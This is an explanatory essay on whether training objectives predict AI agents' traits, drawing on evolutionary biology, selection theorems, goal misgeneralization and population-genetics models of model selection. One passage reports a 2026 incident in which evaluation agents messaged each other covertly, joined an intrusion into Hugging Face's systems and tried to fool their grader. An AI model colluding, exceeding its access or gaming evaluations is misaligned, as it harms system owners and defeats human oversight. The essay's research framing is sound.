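# Whether the training objective predicts which traits trained AI agents acquire

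## The question and the terms it needs

A training objective is a quantity that developers choose and train a machine-learning system to increase or decrease, such as the reward for finishing a task or the error in predicting the next word of a text. Training produces an agent with traits, which are lasting, measurable dispositions such as a preference for one strategy over another, a habit of flattering the user, or a tendency to deceive. How well the objective predicts those traits is an open question in AI safety. Much of the thinking on it borrows from evolutionary biology, where researchers have argued for more than fifty years over how much of an organism natural selection can explain.

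Suppose a developer trains twenty agents to leave a maze with two doors, left and right, and leaving by either one earns a point. Each agent comes from its own training run, which is one execution of the training recipe from start to finish. The runs differ only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices: the network's starting weights, the order of the practice mazes, and the agent's first exploratory moves. All twenty agents learn to get out, but fourteen always go left and six always go right. Why did fourteen, rather than some other number, learn to go left?

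The objective may favour left after all. The doors look equally good on the developer's plan, but suppose the reward shrinks a little with every step and the left corridor is one step shorter. Then going left scores better, and longer training should lead at least some of the other six to switch to the left.

Or the doors are exactly equal and the learning algorithm favors the left one. Perhaps the starting network tends to give a slightly higher value to whichever action comes first in the program's list, and "left" comes first. This is usually called inductive bias, a learning algorithm's systematic preference among solutions that score equally well. With a different network, the preference might vanish or reverse even if the reward stayed the same.

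The fourteen-to-six split could also be luck. If each run were a fair coin toss, twenty runs would split at least that unevenly about 11.5 percent of the time. The next batch might well go nine to eleven.

Finally, the agents may have formed the habit early in training and kept it. Suppose the right-hand door stayed shut for the first hundred practice mazes. The agents learned to go left, kept earning points for it, and mostly had no reason to change when the other door opened. This is path dependence, which means that the final agent depends on the details and order of its training. The term covers several different things.

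The four explanations can combine. Chance may decide which door an agent goes through first, and the reward for that success may then reinforce the same choice for the rest of the run. Or a mild bias in the algorithm may produce left six times in ten, with chance accounting for the rest of the count. The developer can't distinguish these possibilities from the count of fourteen alone, and has to change something (the corridor, the network, the seeds or the order of the mazes) and see whether the count changes.

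"Objective" needs some care too. It has to include the data or environment on which training measures the score, because the same reward rule can produce opposite traits on different data. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint of the form "another person suggested D", and the experimenters varied how often the hint was right. Where hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. Where hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, changing the hint made almost no difference to the answer. The reward rule never mentioned hints. A reader of the rule alone would have had no idea which kind of model to expect, while a reader who also knew the hint accuracy could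 have made a decent guess. (The experiment used one small model and three seeds per condition, so the exact thresholds shouldn't carry much weight.)

Changing the reward can also change the strategy. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained purely from rewards. It reports that rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to optimal planning, while rewarding each step produced behaviour closest to a short-sighted rule that values information one step ahead.

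For traits, Soubki and colleagues offer a definition that also works for the maze. A scoring function $s(x,a)$ gives a number to each pair of an input $x$ and an output $a$, and the model's trait level is the average of that number over the outputs it produces:

$$T = \mathbb{E}[s(x,a)].$$

Let $s$ be 1 for a left exit and 0 for a right exit. An agent's trait level is then the share of its exits that go left. A batch of twenty agents can have an average trait level of 0.7 because fourteen always go left and six never do, or because each agent goes left seven times in ten. A developer who plans to release one agent would want to know which is the case, and the batch average doesn't show it.

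### Populations, and what counts as selection

A population here is a set of trained agents, and it can be one of three kinds. The first is repeated runs of one recipe, like the twenty maze agents, where no run affects another. The second is agents that learn together. If the developer trained all twenty in one maze at the same time, a crowd at the left door would make the right door the better choice, so what each agent learned would depend on what the others were doing. The third is a lineage, a chain of models in which each inherits weights, data or outputs from an earlier one. The developer could create one by copying some of the agents, modifying the copies, keeping a few and building the next batch from those.

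Traits spread through a population of models by copying. Selection is a change in how common a trait is because the agents or behaviours that have it score better. Drift is a change caused by chance sampling, not by a difference in score. If the developer draws ten of the twenty agents by lot and makes two copies of each, the fourteen left-goers may become twelve or sixteen, even though neither door is better. If the lottery is repeated for long enough, every agent will use the same door, a state that biologists call fixation. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the population. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) uses "drift" in almost the opposite sense. It studies student models that absorb a preference from training on another model's outputs, and it uses "drift" for a sustained push in one direction and "fluctuations" for the random part.

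Gradient descent, the standard training method, works on a single model. It calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. No models compete and nobody copies a winner, so this is not selection, even though the score goes up and bad behaviour disappears. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls it "developmental optimisation", which makes it more like an organism's growth than the evolution of a species. On his account, selection among models also requires that new models inherit much from old ones, that the lineages differ, and that developers be more likely to copy or build on the models that do well in use. He thinks these conditions are more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market.

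There is an apparent conflict here. Dalla Riva says that a single training run is not the process that the Price equation analyses, the Price equation being a formula from 1970 for how the average of a trait changes under selection. Soubki and colleagues derive exactly that equation for a single run. For a trait that one can read off the output itself, it takes the form

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

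where $\omega$ is the probability of an output after a training step divided by its probability before. If outputs that show the trait tend to gain probability, the trait level rises, whether or not the reward has anything to do with the trait.

I think the two positions are compatible because they define the population differently. Soubki and colleagues count input-output pairs as its members, so selection among behaviours happens within one run, whereas Dalla Riva counts whole models, and one run contains only one of those. The equation follows by algebra from the definitions. In the hint experiment, its estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change, which shows that sampling can estimate the terms well, but not that anyone could have predicted the change. Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting.

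The kind of population can change what the objective predicts. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine a lineage of copies that all face the same choice between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which is rewarded 80 percent of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent choose good conduct, even though each member then succeeds only 68 percent of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). The prediction that agents will do whatever most often earns the reward therefore holds for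 a single copy but not for the lineage. Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change if the copies don't all face the same conditions or if a wrong choice isn't fatal.

### Where the question comes from

Biologists had a version of this argument about evolution. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that mammals replace the letters of their DNA far too fast for selection to be responsible. As the historians Dietrich and Aronson recount, an earlier calculation by J. B. S. Haldane had allowed about one replacement every 300 generations, because each replacement by selection requires some individuals to die or fail to breed. Kimura concluded that most of the changes must be neutral, making no difference to survival, and that they spread by random drift. His paper *The Rate of Molecular Evolution Considered from the Standpoint of Population Genetics* soon added a second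 argument, that related proteins change at a remarkably constant rate. Comparing a haemoglobin chain of various mammals with the carp's gives about the same rate as comparing two different chains within mammals, as expected if neutral mutations spread at random.

The dispute has not fully ended, but researchers now mostly ask how much selection and drift each contribute. In *Half a Century of Controversy*, Galtier (2024) concludes that later data refuted the claim that most observable changes are neutral, but also showed beyond doubt that drift is important in protein evolution. Estimates of the share of protein changes that are adaptive range from almost zero to about 90 percent, depending on the species and partly on the genes and methods.

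Galtier's history describes how biologists mistook a bias in inheritance for an adaptation. Mammals and birds have long stretches of DNA that are rich in the letters G and C, and since both groups are warm-blooded, biologists proposed that the pattern was an adaptation to warm blood. The idea lasted for decades without empirical support. The actual cause was a quirk of inheritance that passes on G and C slightly more often than A and T, whatever the effect on the animal. It leaves traces in the genome that look like those of selection. A learning algorithm's inductive bias could mislead a developer in much the same way, because its effects are steady and repeatable and so look like something the reward must have favoured.

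The argument about visible traits came from Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that are always left where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, the mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making this mistake about animals, and listed other ways in which a trait can arise. It may spread to a whole population by chance, it may be a by-product of selection on something else, or it may be one of several equally good solutions, with the outcome depending on history. Their example of the last is *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail that develops a white, thick, squat shell on windy coasts. It has two routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and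 all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Since the combinations are equally good, there is no reason to ask why one island's snails have the best one.

Gould and Lewontin also objected to how biologists accepted explanations. One researcher, Barash, had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The resident males attacked it less each time, and Barash explained that a male has less to fear from a rival once the eggs are there. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might have recognised the same dummy. Barash had not done the obvious check, which was to show the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Someone who sees fourteen agents go left and starts thinking up advantages of the left door is likewise explaining a result without first testing the alternatives.

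Borrowing these ideas from biology calls for some caution. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* notes that biologists still poorly understand how much neutral evolution affects visible traits, as opposed to molecules. An agent's habits are more like visible traits than like letters of DNA, so Kimura's success with proteins is not evidence that drift matters much for AI agents. The paper does confirm that the doubts Gould and Lewontin raised are still open.

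In AI safety, the question becomes the alignment problem, which is whether an agent trained on a specified reward will end up with the goals its developer intended. This can fail in two ways. First, the objective may determine the trait but be mistaken. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse a mathematical model of agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, a wider search only gets the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Someone who knew the evaluator's actual target could predict this outcome very well. Second, the objective may be correct as far as it goes but not determine the trait, so that something else does. Correcting the score helps in the first case but may do nothing in the second.

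Behaviour in real incidents is seldom easy to classify. Brennan and colleagues describe a case from the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that agents put much effort into understanding or fooling the grader, but they also found refusals and restraint. Brennan and colleagues add that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour.

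### Three things "predict" can mean

Someone who claims to predict a trait from the objective may be making a claim about the average over many runs. If the maze recipe works like a fair coin toss, for example, the average can be predicted very accurately. Out of 2,000 trained agents, the share that goes left will almost certainly be between 47 and 53 percent.

More runs narrow the uncertainty about the average, but not about what the next agent will do. If the true rate is 70 percent, a developer who predicts "left" for a particular agent has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, however many earlier agents were observed. A recipe can therefore have a predictable average even when the result of a single run is hard to predict, and a developer who can afford only one run needs to predict that result.

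The claim may also be about behaviour out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those met in training. Suppose the training maze always had a window beside the left door. Some of the fourteen agents may have learned to go left and others to go towards the window, but they would all behave the same way in that maze. If the window is moved, the two groups will go different ways. Dalla Riva proves that a language model can similarly reach the lowest possible prediction error on its training texts while treating any two states of the world as identical if those texts never distinguish them. If users then ask about the difference, the model must do worse than it could have. His theorem describes the best possible model under the objective, and he says it does not guarantee where an actual training run will end up.

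## What the training objective alone determines

Some traits follow from the objective, and researchers have proved this for a few of them. They usually assume that an agent scores at or near the maximum, then show that no agent without the trait could score so well. These proofs are the strongest case for predicting traits from the objective because they hold regardless of the random seed, network design or training history.

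### What it costs to ignore a difference

Dalla Riva's theorem about language models quantifies how much lacking a trait, the ability to tell two states of the world apart, adds to a model's prediction loss. The loss is measured in bits. A model that gave probability $q$ to the word that actually comes next has a loss of $-\log_2 q$ bits, so the loss is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a fifty-fifty guess.

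Suppose a model trains on the medical notes of two hospitals, half of them from each, and a letterhead shows where each note comes from. After the words "for the headache we gave", the next word is "aspirin" 90 percent of the time at one hospital and 60 percent of the time at the other. Otherwise it is "paracetamol". A model that uses the letterhead can predict 0.9 in one case and 0.6 in the other, and its average loss is then

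$$\tfrac{1}{2}H(0.9)+\tfrac{1}{2}H(0.6)=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.469+0.971)=0.720\text{ bits},$$

where $H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in a choice between two words. If the notes contain no other clue, no model can do better, because the doctors themselves vary.

A model that ignores the letterhead has to make the same prediction at both hospitals. Its best choice is the average, 0.75, which gives a loss of $H(0.75)=0.811$ bits. Ignoring the letterhead therefore raises the loss by about 0.091 bits each time the phrase comes up.

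The theorem generalises this to any number of states and contexts. Write $W$ for the state of the world (here, which hospital), $C$ for the preceding text and $Y$ for the next word. A model in effect sorts the states into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. For a given group, the best prediction is the average of its members' next-word probabilities, weighted by how common each member is. Putting that prediction into the loss gives the lowest loss that the grouping allows:

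$$L^* = H(Y\mid C,W) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}_x(C)\Big].$$

The term $H(Y\mid C,W)$ is the irreducible entropy, the uncertainty that remains even when the state is known exactly. The weight $\pi_x$ is the probability that the state belongs to group $x$, and $\mathrm{JS}_x$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average extra loss from using the group's prediction instead of each member's own. In the hospital example, the extra loss is 0.105 bits on notes from the first hospital and 0.078 on notes from the second, for an average of 0.091. The divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only if all members of the group have the same next-word probabilities. So a model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it keeps apart every pair of states that the training texts distinguish.

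The formula also averages over contexts, so the penalty for ignoring the letterhead can be very small. Suppose the headache phrase accounts for 1 percent of what the model has to predict, and the two hospitals write identically everywhere else. Ignoring the letterhead then raises the average loss by about 0.0009 bits per word. The model that reads the letterhead still scores better on the objective, but only slightly, and a learning algorithm with a slight bias toward simpler solutions might produce the model that ignores it.

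Adding training texts can force a model to make new distinctions. It never removes the increase in training loss from ignoring an old distinction, although it makes that increase smaller on average. Dalla Riva tested the effect of changing the data on small transformers that he trained to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. He varied how much of the training code still had its brackets, then measured how much more predictable correctly bracketed code was to the models than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was about zero when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. None of the training code was labelled as correct or incorrect, so knowing the objective, including its data, would have been enough here to predict the direction of the trait.

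### Selection theorems

Alignment researchers call a result of this sort a selection theorem if it covers a broad class of environments. The name comes from *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post in which John Wentworth proposed collecting and improving such results. He wanted to know what kinds of goals and world models agents tend to acquire through evolution, machine-learning training or competitive markets, including agents that developers create unintentionally.

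The best-known examples are coherence theorems. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has the drink it started with and three pennies less, and a trader can repeat this until its money runs out. An agent that refused the swaps would have the same drink and more money, so its strategy dominates the first one. The theorems show that in certain betting set-ups, an agent whose strategy is not dominated in this way behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

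These theorems compare strategies but don't explain how an agent acquires one. Wentworth acknowledges this in *Selection Theorems*, where he expects selection to favour the dominating strategy, all else equal. But if the agent never meets the trader in training, it loses nothing by having circular preferences, and there is no pressure to remove them. The conclusion also changes when an agent has internal state, such as a memory. An undominated agent may then behave like a committee with several utility functions, where it can't improve on one without doing worse on another.

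Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows only that some best controller of a system responds in a fixed way to each of the system's states, and a controller that did the same thing in every state could qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although people often cite it as proof. Two papers from Google DeepMind prove something much closer to that claim.

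### Why capable agents need a world model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that sees part of its environment and makes one decision. In its example, a doctor moves to a new ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment and must sort the patients by risk without experimenting. To do this well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

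The theorem covers any agent whose expected utility stays within $\delta$ of the best possible under each of a large enough set of such changes. The set must include every way of altering a variable's value that doesn't depend on the other variables, and every random mixture of these alterations. An observer could then use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact if $\delta$ is zero. For small $\delta$, the error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit weak causal links.

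The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision flips. Say that treating a patient is better than not treating by an amount $\Delta_A$ after change A, and worse by an amount $\Delta_B$ after change B. If A happens with probability $q$ and B otherwise, treating is the better decision as long as

$$q\,\Delta_A > (1-q)\,\Delta_B.$$

If an optimal agent switches at $q=0.25$, the observer can infer that $\Delta_A$ is three times $\Delta_B$. From enough of these switching points, they can work out the whole causal model, including relations between variables that the agent never sees directly.

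The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that matter for its utility, which suits a classifier better than a robot (Richens and Everitt expect that they can remove this restriction). The best decision must depend on the environment. The proof also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average. Above all, the agent must be robust to changes in every variable, and few real systems would be. Richens and Everitt add that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn the causal model but does not guarantee that it will. If the data fit "the disease causes the symptom" and "the symptom causes the disease" equally well, more of the same data won't show which is true.

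Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let the agent's actions change the environment. Their agent has to achieve many goals in one environment, whereas the earlier agent had one goal in many environments. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Now let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

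$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To get this estimate, an observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. One might be that an action leads to a given result at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other that it does so more than 30 times. A competent agent has to choose the more likely one. The observer can then vary the number 30 and estimate the probability of the result from the point where the agent's choice changes.

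Suppose an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 50 subgoals. If an action has a 50 percent chance of some result, the bound requires the agent's policy to encode that chance to within about 0.11. With 500 subgoals, the margin shrinks to about 0.03. For a result with a 1 percent chance, the margin at 50 subgoals is about 0.02. That is larger than the chance itself, so the agent may act as though the result never happens, and the theorem offers little reassurance to a developer worried about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues note that such gaps in the required knowledge exist for any agent that is less than optimal or has a limited horizon.

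The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the complete state. It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even a perfect policy may contain no information about the probabilities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. This could be true of agents that pursue only immediate results, but not of agents that reliably achieve long-range goals.

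The proof requires an agent to do fairly well on every goal, which real agents will not do. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and these agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The result therefore seems to hold under weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least in a toy environment. Other researchers are trying to relax the remaining conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the assumption that the agent sees everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

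The theorems establish that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they don't establish whether the agent uses this information to plan or what it wants, and both matter for predicting its traits. Richens and colleagues begin with an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives and work out what it must know. Richens and Everitt prove that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions for any utility function over the environment's variables, so the same knowledge would serve an agent with excellent goals or terrible ones.

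### When two goals earn the same reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed early on that the training objective can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The only reward was 10 points for taking the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

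Reaching the coin and going right are tied here, like the left door and the window beside it in the maze. An agent that pursues either goal perfectly earns 10 points on every level:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\text{coin})=J_{\text{train}}(\text{right})=10.$$

In the hospital example, training could at least act on a difference of 0.0009 bits. Here the difference is exactly zero, and more training on the same levels won't change that.

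Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds, which suggests an inductive bias rather than luck.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, and kept going right. However, the training method also uses a "critic", a component that estimates future reward and guides the learning of the component that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. A single training run had thus produced two different substitutes for the intended goal, the coin.

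The easiest way to break a tie between goals that score equally well in training is to change the data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. An agent that missed all of those coins would have lost only 0.2 points per level on average, so a small difference in score can be enough to break the tie. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level taught agents to find coins anywhere.

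But small differences don't always have this effect. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Going straight to the corner was now an imperfect strategy, but agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The reward favoured looking for the cheese in both cases, and it would have been hard to guess from the objective alone how much variation the agents needed to learn to do so.

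The learning algorithm can also change the outcome while the rewards stay the same. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without receiving any information about reward there, and it did pursue the coin. It had seen more of the game than the original agents, but it had received no additional reward to indicate which goal was correct.

Ties can also arise between an object's colour and its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Both choices are reasonable extensions of what it had learned, and the reward had never required it to choose between colour and shape.

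Language models face the same problem with texts unlike their training data. Dalla Riva trained small models on English, French and German, then tested them on Italian and Finnish, and finally on the Voynich manuscript, a book in an undeciphered script. At each step, the models' predictions got worse and the models disagreed more with each other. This is consistent with the objective constraining models less on texts further from the training data, although a lack of skill in the unfamiliar languages could also contribute. Dalla Riva also warns that keeping the right distinctions doesn't make a model honest, because it may represent the truth correctly and still mislead its users.

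### What the proofs assume about training

Each of these proofs assumes an agent that already scores well, and training may not produce one. In the hospital example, a model could come within 0.001 bits of the best possible loss, which a developer could reasonably call nearly optimal, and still ignore the letterhead.

Limited data makes this harder. Dalla Riva derives a bound on how many predictions a model has to train on before the model with the best score on the sample reliably makes the right distinctions. If there are only the two hospitals, every word that can occur has a probability of at least 0.1, and training finds the exact minimum on the sample, then about 116 million predictions are enough for 95 percent confidence. The bound is cautious, and far fewer might be enough. But if training stops 0.0009 bits or more above the minimum, the guarantee no longer holds, however large the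 sample is. The bound also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its distinctions, which real networks may not do.

The proofs also assume that the data or the environment stays the same. In reinforcement learning this is rarely true of the data, because the agent's behaviour determines what it sees. In the two-door maze described earlier, an agent that always goes left learns nothing about what is behind the right-hand door, so it could score perfectly on its recent experience whatever it believed was there. Language models have a slower version of the problem. Dalla Riva points out that text written by models enters the training data of later ones and changes what those models have to predict.

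The remaining condition is capacity, since a network may be too small to keep apart all the states that the data distinguish. The lowest loss it can reach is then above the irreducible entropy, and it reaches that loss by dropping the distinctions that reduce loss the least. If there is room for only one distinction, and separating the hospitals lowers the loss by 0.0009 bits while separating two dialects lowers it by 0.02, the optimal network separates the dialects and treats the hospitals alike. A developer could predict this only by knowing the network's capacity as well as the objective. Letting a model write out intermediate steps can help it use a distinction it already makes, but no prompt can make a model with fixed weights tell the hospitals apart if it responds to both the same way in every context.

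## Selection against chance in a finite population of models

The proofs in the previous section concern a single model and the objective it trains on. Developers also train groups of models, copy the ones that do well on some test and discard the rest. This procedure has two objectives, one for training each model and one for selecting which models survive. A trait that doesn't affect how well a model does on the first may greatly affect how well it does on the second. Chance also affects which models survive, because the group is finite and often small.

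DeepMind introduced a well-known method of this kind, population-based training, in 2017. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) describes how it works. A group of networks trains in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that gradient descent does not change. After perhaps 10,000 training steps, the program scores every network, typically on data held back from training, and replaces some of the weaker ones with copies of stronger ones. Each copy keeps its parent's weights, but the program slightly alters its hyperparameters before training resumes.

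Evolutionary search can work without gradients. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) evolves populations of up to 40 language models using 200 examples of each new task, and reports relative gains of up to 54.8 percent over the best model in the starting population.

In the simplest case, a developer saves several checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training), tests them and builds on the best one. This is a single generation of selection with one survivor, and all later models inherit whatever other traits the survivor had. If one of five equally good checkpoints has a habit of flattering users, the whole lineage has a one-in-five chance of starting with it.

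### The Wright-Fisher process

Biologists' standard model of copying with luck takes its name from the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Suppose there are $N$ models and a share $x$ of them carry some trait. Carriers have an advantage $s$, meaning that a carrier can expect $1+s$ copies for every copy that another model can expect. One generation then goes like this:

1. Give each carrier a weight of $1+s$ and every other model a weight of 1.
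2. Draw one model at random as a parent, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. Copy the parent, perhaps with a small random change (a mutation).
4. Return the parent to the pool and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N$ copies. Then discard the old models.

If only one model has the advantage, its chance in each draw is about $(1+s)/N$ instead of $1/N$. As the teaching notes of watchgen point out, this bias is small in any one generation but compounds over many. Meanwhile the draws themselves are random, so one model may leave three copies and an equally good one none. For small $s$, the two effects on the carriers' share in one generation are roughly

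$$\text{selection: } s\,x(1-x),\qquad \text{chance: } \pm\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{N}}.$$

Fourteen of the twenty maze agents from the first section go left. If going left has an advantage of $s=0.01$, selection adds an average of 0.04 left-goers in one generation, while chance typically changes their number by two in either direction. With 1,000 agents, 700 of them left-goers, selection adds about two and chance changes the number by about fourteen.

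So chance has the larger effect in a single generation even among 1,000 agents. But selection always pushes the same way while random steps partly cancel out, so the total effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of generations, and that of chance only with the square root. In the group of 1,000, the two effects are equal after about 50 generations. In the group of twenty, this would take about 2,400 generations, but drift alone makes all twenty agents the same after about 24 on average, leaving no differences for selection to act on.

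### The Price equation

The Wright-Fisher process is a model of how copying might work. The Price equation, by contrast, holds for any population in which descendants can be traced to parents. Let $z$ be a model's trait value, $w$ the number of copies it leaves and $\Delta z$ the average difference between its copies and itself. Then

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w},$$

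where a bar means the population average. In words, the average trait changes for two reasons: models with more of the trait may leave more copies, and the copies may differ from their parents. The formula that Soubki and colleagues used for a single training run is a version of the first term.

For the twenty maze agents, let $z$ be 1 for a left-goer and 0 for a right-goer, with expected copies of 1.01 and 1. The covariance is 0.0021, so the share of left-goers should rise from 0.700 to about 0.702. If the draw instead produces sixteen left-goers, and $w$ is the number of copies each agent actually left, the equation still holds exactly, but the covariance is 0.1, nearly all of it due to chance. A developer who computes the covariance from actual numbers of copies has measured selection and drift together, and can separate them only by knowing each model's chances before the draw.

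The covariance also doesn't identify causes. Copying a model copies everything about it, so a useless or harmful habit spreads if it is in the same model as a useful skill. Dalla Riva applies the equation to training recipes and gives a condition under which selection can't lower a recipe trait on average, which is that more of the trait never makes the evaluation result worse when everything else about the recipe is held fixed. He warns that the condition can fail, for example when post-training improves a proxy and damages what the developer cares about.

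The population can also consist of a single model's answers. The five-week project *value dynamics*, described on the forum LessWrong, uses population genetics to forecast how a value installed in a model changes when a judge repeatedly selects among that model's answers.

### How often a new trait takes over

Suppose a mutation gives one model a useful new trait. The chance that that model's descendants eventually make up the whole population is called the fixation probability, and Kimura found a formula for it.

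Let $u(x)$ be the probability of fixation when the carriers' share is $x$. One more generation may raise or lower this probability, but on average it must stay the same. With the sizes of selection and chance given above, that condition becomes

$$s\,x(1-x)\,u'(x)+\frac{x(1-x)}{2N}\,u''(x)=0.$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ cancels. Since $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, the solution is

$$u(x)=\frac{1-e^{-2Nsx}}{1-e^{-2Ns}},$$

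and a single new carrier, with $x=1/N$, has a fixation probability of

$$u=\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

This formula is an approximation for small $s$ and applies to haploid individuals, which have one parent's worth of genes, as a copied model does. If $s$ is zero, it reduces to $1/N$, because each of $N$ equally good models is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones.

| Advantage of the new trait | 20 models | 1,000 models |
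|---|---|---|
| $s=0.01$ (slightly useful) | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| $s=0$ (neutral) | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| $s=-0.01$ (slightly harmful) | 0.041 | about 4 in 100 billion |

Among twenty models, the useful trait is only slightly more likely to take over than the neutral one, and the harmful trait only slightly less likely. Among 1,000, the useful trait is about twenty times as likely to take over as the neutral one, and the harmful trait has practically no chance. The strength of selection relative to chance depends on the product $Ns$, which is 0.2 in the small population and 10 in the large one. When $Ns$ is well below 1, a trait's chance of taking over is almost the same as if it had no effect on the score. Selection has a clear effect only when $Ns$ is well above 1.

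The large population still loses the useful trait 98 times out of 100. The risk is greatest at the start, when only one model carries the trait and has a 36 percent chance of leaving no copies in the first generation. The trait would have to arise independently about 35 times to have an even chance of taking over. Some search programs always keep the best model, which helps if the test correctly identifies it.

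Chance is much less likely to eliminate a trait that is already common. If 700 of 1,000 agents go left and doing so has an advantage of 0.01, the habit is almost certain to take over. If 14 of 20 agents go left with the same advantage, the probability that the habit takes over is 74 percent, compared with 70 percent if the doors were equally good. A developer with a large population can therefore predict from the score which of two common traits will take over, but which useful new traits become common still depends heavily on luck.

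### From test scores to selection

Developers observe scores, not $s$, and the conversion depends on the copying rule. A common choice is softmax selection, also called Boltzmann selection, which picks a parent with probability proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $F$ is the model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. If a trait raises the score by $\Delta$, then

$$1+s=e^{\beta\Delta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\approx\beta\Delta\ \text{ when } \beta\Delta \text{ is small}.$$

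An extra percentage point of accuracy ($\Delta=0.01$) gives $s=0.01$ at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=100$, the strength that Borghi and colleagues use in their simplest experiments, it gives $s=1.72$, which means 2.7 times as many copies.

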